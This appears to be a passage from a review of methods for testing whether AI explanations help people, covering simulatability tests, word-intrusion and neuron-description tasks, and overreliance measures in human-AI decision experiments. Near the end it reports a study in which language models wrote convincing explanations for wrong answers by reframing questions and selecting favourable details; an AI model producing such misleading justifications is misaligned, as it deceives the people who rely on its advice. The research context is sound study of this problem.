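Very easy questions can make explanations look good if there is no baseline. For the task of choosing between replies, Chen and colleagues gave the question-writing models examples to imitate. In one example, someone asks how to print a design on a T-shirt so that it won't wash off. One reply gives detailed instructions and the other suggests looking for videos on YouTube. A reader could guess which reply the model would prefer without seeing any explanation of its earlier choices.

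Questions can also be too far from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise another of Chen and colleagues' examples, in which a model's explanation gives the weight of a hummingbird as 2 grams and of a pea as 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, people need to know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was bad.

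This may partly explain why Hong and Roth's volunteers did so badly on the follow-ups written by language models. With explanations, they got only 47% to 58% right, compared with about 80% precision for Chen and colleagues' annotators on the same collection of questions. Those annotators could skip follow-ups, but they would still have scored about 67% overall if they had guessed on the ones they skipped. Hong and Roth's question writers seem to have seen only GPT-4's yes-or-no answer, not its explanation, so their follow-ups may have been less closely related to what the explanation covered.

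Mayne and colleagues avoid invented questions by using real records, such as two patients who differ in at most two characteristics. Their measure divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The result was between 11% and 37% when language models were the predictors. The same calculation for Hong and Roth's volunteers gives 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%. The two studies differ in almost every other way, so we can't attribute the gap to the predictors alone.

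In other experiments with model predictors, the results also depended heavily on the questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from ordinary self-explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that was more useful for prediction. Scores rose by 35 points on questions about planted hints but only 2 on general questions, although the researchers scored the two types differently.

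The right test questions depend on the purpose of the test. A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers predict a model's decisions should probably test the officers on pairs of real applications, because those are what they will see at work. An auditor who suspects discrimination would need pairs that differ in religion or neighbourhood, even if such pairs are rare in practice.

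### Summaries and medical advice

People can predict a yes or a no, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, adapted the procedure to news summaries and to answers to patients' questions. They had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into small pieces. If an explanation states that a summary should include the key event and important quotes, for example, those are two pieces. A new article is usable if it contains everything the explanation mentions, and precision is the share of the pieces that appear in the model's summary of it:

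precision = pieces found in the new output / pieces in the explanation

For medical questions, the new question had to include the pieces describing the patient, and the output had to include the suggested actions.

| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, reasoning first | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation afterwards | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, reasoning first | 0.52 | 0.20 |
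| Generality, explanation afterwards | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Usable test inputs | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations help users predict summaries better. But they had no condition without explanations, so their results can't show that explanations improved anyone's predictions. Almost any competent news summary mentions the main event, and an explanation with only this prediction will score well while giving readers no new information. The researchers also told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract and warned it of heavy penalties for giving away the topic. The higher generality for news is therefore partly a result of the prompt.

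The medical results are harder to interpret. When the researchers had the model write outputs that followed its explanations, these got a perfect score of 1.00. They infer that the low medical scores reflect the model's behaviour and not a fault in the method. However, GPT-4 Turbo had split 13 of the 30 medical explanations incorrectly, in one case listing a possible cause, heat-induced asthma, as a symptom. A model's advice can also change for good reasons, even though its first explanation could have been accurate about its first answer. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise who adds that they have just started taking a high-caffeine supplement. The model might now advise them to stop taking the supplement, when before it would have suggested gentler exercise.

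The six annotators, all students, read the finished output and ticked off the pieces they found in it, without making any predictions. This measures whether the model did what its explanation implied, but a reader may expect quite different things from those on the checklist.

Chen and colleagues suggested another approach to open-ended tasks, in which people would see the model's real output among several fakes and use the explanation to pick it out. The fakes would need careful design. For example, if the explanation for a summary is that names are important, the fake summaries should leave names out. People would again be making predictions, and the researchers would know what score to expect from guessing.

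## Matching and odd-one-out tasks for images and single neurons

Chen and colleagues suggested testing summaries by asking people to pick the real item out of a set of fakes. Researchers were already using similar tasks by 2009 to test things that have no yes-or-no output to predict, such as a list of words or a single neuron. People should find the answer easily if the explanation is informative and do little better than guessing if it isn't. The tasks also have a known chance level, which can replace a control group if people have no other way to find the answer.

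### Taxis in a list about politics

A topic model is a program that finds themes in a collection of documents but doesn't name them. People see the most probable words for each theme and have to work out that "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting" is about art. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether such lists make sense to people, using a task they called word intrusion.

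Each question combined a topic's five most probable words with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just for being rare. Participants saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. Most people pick "apple" out of *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*. With *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, they can only guess and have a one-in-six chance of being right.

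A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder:

precision = people who picked the intruder / all people who did the task

Eight online workers did each task, so if six of them pick "apple", precision is 6/8, or 0.75. One real topic, from *New York Times* articles, consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", so at most one found the real intruder, and precision was no higher than 0.125. That is below the 0.167 expected from guessing, even though four of the topic's five words fit together. The score alone doesn't show whether a topic is incoherent or has one bad word, but the individual answers do, because people who are guessing don't all choose the same word.

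In a second task, topic intrusion, people saw the title and opening of a document with four topics and had to pick the intruder, the topic the model considered improbable for that document. A correct answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores lower if the model gave the chosen topic a larger share of the document. If the intruder's share is 1% and someone picks a topic with a share of 20%, the score is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. Scores were high for an encyclopedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and low for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

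Chang and colleagues compared three types of topic model. The type that was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents did worst on both tasks, so a developer who chose a model by its predictions could easily end up with topics that readers find harder to use.

### Four explanations of one bird

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) built matching tasks for four methods of explaining image classifiers and tried the tasks on 950 online participants. Grad-CAM, which was also in Colin and colleagues' prediction test, can produce heatmaps for an existing model. BagNet is a model that adds up evidence from small regions of the image and shows that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches of training photographs, called prototypes.

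In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction's explanation and judged whether the prediction was right, so guessing would give 50%. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct answer, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers hid the names of the answers to stop people from relying on what they already knew. These are the results for photographs of birds:

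| Explanation | Believed the model when it was right | Believed the model when it was wrong | Picked the right bird out of four when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust. But nobody judged predictions without an explanation, because the names were hidden and there would have been nothing to judge. People who assume that an AI is usually right would have given similar answers. People were, however, bad at rejecting wrong predictions. They believed right predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones with Grad-CAM, and only 3 points more often with ProtoTree.

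The results of the distinction task were more worrying. When the model was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the right bird 26.4% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers asked which bird the model had chosen, 53.6% of the answers were correct. The heatmaps helped people somewhat in identifying the model's choice but barely helped them judge whether it was correct.

BagNet always chooses the answer with the reddest heatmap, so people could find its choice just by comparing colours. They found it only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong, presumably because the four heatmaps looked so alike.

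Participants also rated how well the prototypes matched the parts of the image the model had paired them with. For ProtoTree, these ratings barely correlated (.06) with the model's own similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that such fine-grained ratings of a vague quality are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which many of these models don't do. Participants also made only the last two decisions in ProtoTree, because the full tree has 511 decision points and overwhelmed people in pilot studies.

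Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. They gave these figures after learning how they had scored, even though the explanations had done little to help them catch mistakes.

### Which photograph activates the unit?

An image classifier contains many units, each of which produces a number, called its activation, for every image. One way to explain a unit is feature visualization, in which software adjusts a synthetic image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can tell from these images what a unit responds to.

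Participants saw reference images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, they were close to the chance level of 50%. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When people saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

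These scores are close to a best case, because the researchers chose pairs in which one photograph activated the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. People may also have succeeded by matching whole pictures. If all the references show dogs, a participant can pick the photograph with a dog without knowing whether the unit responds to snouts, fur or grass.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with a harder task. People predicted how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% without any visualizations, and simpler kinds of images helped about as much. This 8-point gain is much smaller than the gain of about 30 points in the first experiment, which suggests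 that people had mostly learned which pictures go together and much less about which part of a picture matters.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) later compared nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and units in the newest networks seemed harder to interpret than those in older ones. As with the topic models, better performance didn't bring better interpretability. But the test measures one unit at a time, so a network that spreads each concept over many units would score badly even if people could understand the units in combination.

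### Describing a neuron in words

Researchers can also describe a neuron in words. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common test of a description is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits each one. The score is the share of inputs it fits.

This test gives high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a neuron activates only for Dalmatians. The description "animals" fits all of its top images and scores 100%, because the raters never see the cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive.

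Language models have too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and test the descriptions in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. This is forward simulation with a model in place of the human participant. The score was mainly the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

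Contractors in this study wrote descriptions as a benchmark, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than theirs. Contractors also evaluated descriptions to check the automatic score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the worry was that a description might predict a neuron well in a way that only another model could understand. People preferred the descriptions with higher scores, which is reassuring on that point, but a preference between two descriptions doesn't show that either is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether neurons activated on all and only the text that their descriptions covered, and found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

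### What it costs to ask people properly

Raters need to see inputs of all kinds to catch descriptions like "animals". *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores a description by the correlation, across 50,000 images, between a neuron's activation and whether the description fits the image. Labelling all the images for one description would cost about $600, and evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million.

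The labels are also noisy because online workers were wrong about 23% of the time. This matters most for rare concepts. If 50 out of 1,000 images contain a Dalmatian, a worker with that error rate on every kind of image would correctly mark about 39 of the 50, but would also mark about 219 images without one.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost in two ways. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, to find the most informative images to show people, then reweighted the results to avoid biasing the estimate. They also combined several workers' answers with Bayes' rule, which takes account of how rare the concept is. If a concept appears in 5% of images and two workers out of three report seeing it, the probability that it is there is

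(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Even if all three workers report it, the probability is only about 0.66.

With both methods, three workers labelled 180 images for each description, which cost $2.16. The full study cost $2,160 and compared five ways of describing neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, the only one of the five designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, did best, but its average correlation was only about 0.2. Newer methods that use language models to write richer descriptions did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce descriptions that are too specific.

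The scoring may have favored Linear Explanations, because its winning version used SigLIP, which also supplied the starting probabilities for combining the workers' answers. When Oikarinen and colleagues instead started from the same probability for every image, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over a simpler method called CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either classifier (*p* = .06 and .43).

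The workers agreed with each other only weakly in the main study, with kappas of .19 and .27. In a trial on ten neurons, their kappa was .40, while three of the researchers reached .77 on a sample of images for the same neurons. Careful raters can therefore agree much better than workers paid five cents for every 15 images. However, no rater could apply some of the descriptions, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one method sometimes produced.

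Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using SigLIP alone when a study can collect fewer than about 100 human ratings per neuron. This advice depends on having a model that recognises the concept, and they warn that specialised descriptions may need expert raters.

### Odd one out, with sentences

A neuron often activates for unrelated things. One neuron in the study above responded to both trains and invertebrates. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

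If a written description of a feature scores badly, either the description is poor or the feature has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these possibilities by leaving out the description and adapting word intrusion to short passages of text. The rater sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

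Human accuracy averaged 64% over 105 features. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven. However, the raters were the researchers themselves, and the features came from a very small language model, with 135 million parameters. The words that activated the feature were highlighted in each passage except the intruder, which had random words highlighted. The raters knew this, so an odd pattern of highlights could sometimes have revealed the intruder.

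Human scores for each feature correlated at .83 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which did the same task. If the correlation holds for larger models, automatic judges could save a lot of money. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, has estimated that an open model could interpret 1.5 million features for about $1,300. Human ratings of that many descriptions, at $2.16 each, would cost more than $3 million. People are likely to be more useful for checking the automatic judges on a sample, but the sample here was small, with 105 features from one small model.

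### The rest of the time

Most of these tasks use examples that activate a unit strongly, but a unit may behave differently at lower activations. In Paulo and Belrose's study, people were 78% accurate on the strongest activations and less accurate on weaker ones. Paulo and Belrose also gave a language model four passages that activated a feature strongly and one that activated it weakly. The model picked out the weak one up to 51% of the time, so the weak examples were often visibly different from the strong ones. In image classifiers, the very highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's effect on the output, so a description can fit every top example and still leave out most of what the neuron does.

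A description that fits at every level of activation still covers only what turns the neuron on. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and no set of example texts would show which. Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects by intervening on them, and found little or no causal influence on the concepts in the neurons' descriptions.

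*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to score whether the effects of changing a feature are interpretable. People could do a matching version of this, in which they read a feature's description and two texts, then pick the text that the model wrote with the feature turned up. If a bank found a feature in its loan model that seemed to represent religion, it would need this kind of evidence, because a feature can activate on every mention of an applicant's faith without affecting who gets a loan.

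## Measuring reliance when people decide with an AI's help

A loan officer has to decide who gets a loan, and she can do that without knowing what a model's neurons respond to or being able to predict its output. To find out whether explanations help people make such decisions, researchers give participants cases to decide, show some of them an AI's advice, and count how often they are right.

### The standard experiment

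The full design has three groups. One decides alone, one sees the AI's answer, and one sees the answer with an explanation. Without the second group, researchers could mistake the effect of the answer for an effect of the explanation.

In a one-stage experiment, people see the case and the advice together and answer once. In a two-stage experiment, they answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links this kind of study to older research in which a "judge" makes a decision with help from an "advisor". *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a third stage by showing people the AI's answer before its explanation, so the researchers could tell which of the two had changed someone's mind.

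Answering before seeing the AI's advice may itself change how people use that advice, as it seems to have done in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices. If a loan officer's software shows the AI's verdict alongside the application, a one-stage experiment, where people see the advice from the start, is probably the better guide to what the officer will do.

Payment also affects how much people rely on an AI, because copying its answers is the quickest way to finish. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly with an AI's help. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when offered 50 cents. An experiment that pays a flat fee may therefore find more overreliance than there would be in a workplace where mistakes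 have serious consequences.

Researchers measure reliance by counting decisions because self-reports are only a rough guide. In Sun's research, people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only .425.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose an AI is right in 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One group of people sees only its answers, and another group also sees explanations.

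| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 of 60 (75%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 15 points | 10 points |
| All answers accepted | 69 | 86 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Right final decisions | 45 + 16 = 61 | 54 + 8 = 62 |

The second row is overreliance, and underreliance is 100% minus the first row. The fifth row is error recovery, which means rejecting a wrong answer and giving the right one. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has given the right one, but with four options people can reject one wrong answer and pick another. The last row is joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right.

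A study that reported only acceptance would make the explanations look like a great success, since it rose from 69 to 86. Accuracy rose by a single point. People accepted more of everything, and this paid off slightly because the AI was right more often than not. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, then

change in accuracy = 0.15*p* − 0.20(1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* is above about 0.57. With an AI that was right in 40 cases out of 100, people who behaved in exactly the same way would go from 54 right decisions to 48.

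The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and here it shrank. But the gap is an imperfect measure because it also narrows when people accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate discernment from a general readiness to say yes, corrects for this by converting both rates to positions on a normal curve. By this method, the two groups have almost the same score (0.42 without explanations and 0.44 with them). So whether the explanations made people's judgment worse or left it about the same depends on the measure.

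### What people thought first

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two-stage experiments and ignore every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

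relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

To apply them to the example, suppose people's first answers are right in 36 of the 60 cases where the AI is right and in 20 of the 40 where it is wrong. Suppose also that nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 9 of 24 (37.5%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
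| Held out against wrong advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

In the first group, people accepted 24 wrong answers from the AI, but they had already given 20 of those answers themselves before seeing the AI's. A one-stage experiment would count all 24 as overreliance.

With more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. On multiple-choice questions, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), one school would classify a switch from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct advice as appropriate reliance, and another as "beneficial over-reliance". Because researchers use these terms differently, it is safer to compare studies by their formulas than by the names of their measures.

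Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw LIME's highlights along with the AI's answer. Each correct decision earned 12 cents. People switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time with highlights and 29.6% without (*p* = .05). They resisted wrong advice 69.5% of the time with highlights and 71.9% without (*p* = .54).

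Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would have significantly reduced the second ratio. I am less sure, because the reported statistics are compatible with a fall of up to about 10 points in that ratio, which would cancel the gain in the first. The researchers also chose reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, although it was normally right 86% of the time. People who ignored most of its advice therefore lost little accuracy in the experiment, but would have lost a lot in normal use.

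### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Teams of people and AIs often do better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone. That suggests people follow the AI too little. Yet most of the teams' mistakes can be wrong AI answers that people accepted, which suggests they follow it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this conflict by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

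They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. They then imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's in every case. Four scores matter:

- *R*₀ is the better of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone.
- *R* is the rational decision-maker's score.
- *R*ₘ is her score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose the best cases for it.
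- *B* is the real person's score.

The losses are then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

In the example, people alone would get 56 cases right and the AI gets 60, so *R*₀ is 60. Both are wrong in 20 cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 80.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which people followed the AI | 13 of 44 | 30 of 44 |
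| Best possible score at that rate (*R*ₘ) | 69 | 74 |
| Actual score (*B*) | 61 | 62 |
| Reliance loss | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Ideally, people would follow the AI in 24 of the 44 disagreements. People without explanations followed it too rarely, and people with explanations followed it too often, though by a smaller margin. The explanations reduced the loss from poor reliance, but people lost almost as much again by following the AI in the wrong cases.

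The score of 80 is an upper limit, calculated as if every case contained enough information to show who is right, which is never true of loans. Guo and colleagues used this kind of upper limit in their main analyses and checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate.

Explanations have no value for a rational decision-maker who already knows the case, the AI's answer and how often such answers are right. Real people know much less and have limited time to think, so an explanation can still help them.

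### Can a team beat both its members?

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people make better use of an AI when they can see how confident it is. In its two-stage experiment, 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Some saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

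People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%. Their trust was better calibrated, but their decisions were no more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and they did worse than the AI at every level of confidence. Even when low confidence gave them good reason to doubt the AI, their own answers were less accurate on average.

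Nine more participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. At every level of AI confidence, they switched about as often as people who saw only the AI's answer. Nine people are too few to show that such charts are useless, although the effect of confidence was large enough to appear in groups of the same size.

A year later, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the earlier studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. Explanations had brought these teams closer to the AI's accuracy, but anything that made people follow the AI more often would also have raised the teams' scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the team 75% and the AI alone 87%.

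Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people, screened many of them out, and ended up with about 100 in each group. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and people earned an extra bonus only if they got above 90%, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

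The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others supported its top two answers. A third, adaptive kind supported the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either could do alone. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88%. On the other two tasks, teams also beat both people and the AI alone, and explanations again brought no significant improvement. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw explanations of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as in the invented example.

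On the LSAT questions, 63% of participants who saw adaptive explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One of the researchers wrote the LSAT explanations, arguing for every wrong option in the same tone as for the right ones. These explanations may have made the AI's mistakes harder to notice than explanations generated by a model at the time would have.

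Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the LSAT results and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it hurt far more, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

More recent results are mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Cohen and colleagues found that people did better with explanations written by a 2025 language model than with the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study.

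### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only if they make the AI's answer easier to check.

Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and its explanation is a line drawn from the entrance to the exit. Finding the path might take minutes, but following the line takes seconds, and if the line never crosses a wall, the answer is right. Computer science has many problems like this, with solutions that are hard to find but easy to verify.

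Highlights can also help people check an AI's answer. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. But if the question is whether a film review is positive, people still have to read the whole review, because a reviewer who writes "the special effects wowed me" may go on to call the film terrible. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider being able to check the answer more important than faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. A path through a maze is just as easy to check if the AI found the exit some other way.

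Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people check the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did not in 21 of the other 24. The last three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, were ambiguous because teams also succeeded without explanations. The pattern looks almost too neat, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. Still, most of the failures involved scores or highlights for predictions about things like reoffending and income, which nobody could verify from the explanation.

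Checking an explanation can also reveal an error without revealing the right answer. If the line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may be another way out. Someone who rejects the AI's answer then has to solve the maze from scratch.

### The price of checking a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea in five experiments with 731 people in total. They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it saves enough of that effort.

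Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. They made no clear difference in the smallest, where people could easily find the exit themselves. For medium mazes, the estimate suggested a benefit but was too uncertain to confirm one.

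In the second experiment, the AI's path appeared as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"). The list contained the same information as the highlights but took much more work to check, and people accepted more wrong answers with it. It was no better than no explanation. In the third experiment, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result is what one would expect if people mostly accept mistakes because they haven't noticed them.

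The fourth experiment used the bonuses of 1 and 50 cents. In the last experiment, people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up more for help with medium mazes than with easy ones, and more for highlights than for written directions.

These are good tests of the theory, but the explanations were ideal because every wrong answer came with a visible error at a particular spot in the maze. The researchers acknowledge that real explanations are less perfect and that some participants enjoyed the mazes, which might have made them more willing to check. A loan officer reading her fortieth application of the day may be less willing to check the AI's explanation.

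### Cases that fit neither account

The effort theory predicts that an explanation won't change people's behavior if it doesn't make checking easier. This doesn't explain why Bansal and colleagues' participants did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was too easy for explanations to help and that the LSAT explanations were too hard to use. Either could explain why explanations didn't help, but not why they made people do worse. The simplest addition to the theory is that explanations also persuade, and that an argument for a wrong answer can make people stop looking for the right one.

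The book reviews are an exception in the other direction. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its answer did 5 points better than those who saw only its confidence, even though people can't use such highlights to verify an answer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these mistakes obvious and may then have learned to rely on the AI less. If so, the benefit came from what people already knew about the task.

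Explanations may also help when people can't check the answer. Palod and colleagues gave people science problems that were too hard for them. Those who read arguments for and against the AI's answer judged it somewhat more accurately than those who saw no explanation. A weak case for an answer is easier to notice next to a strong case against it, though neither case proves whether the answer is right.

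Reliance is harder still to judge in lending, because the loan's outcome is still in the future when the officer decides. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed the advice both times relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she had no way to tell the cases apart. They propose judging her reliance by whether the AI was more likely than she was to be right, given what she could know at the time. To apply that standard, a bank would need to know how accurate the officer and the AI each are on similar applications, including those the bank refused.

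An explanation could still help this officer find a bad reason. She can check whether the debts it lists are the applicant's, and she can object if it lists his religion, even though she can't check whether he will repay.

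## Reliance experiments with explanations written by language models

In most of those decision experiments, the explanations were highlights, numbers, or text that people had written. A language model can write its own explanation for any answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked models to explain wrong answers. The explanations made those answers look right to both people and other models, often by reframing the question or including only the details that suited the answer. The people who rated the explanations agreed poorly with one another, so it's hard to tell how large the effect was.

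A loan officer who reads such explanations all day could see a decent case for every recommendation, including the bad ones.

### How many South Americans live in Brazil?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Half of these answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

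| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

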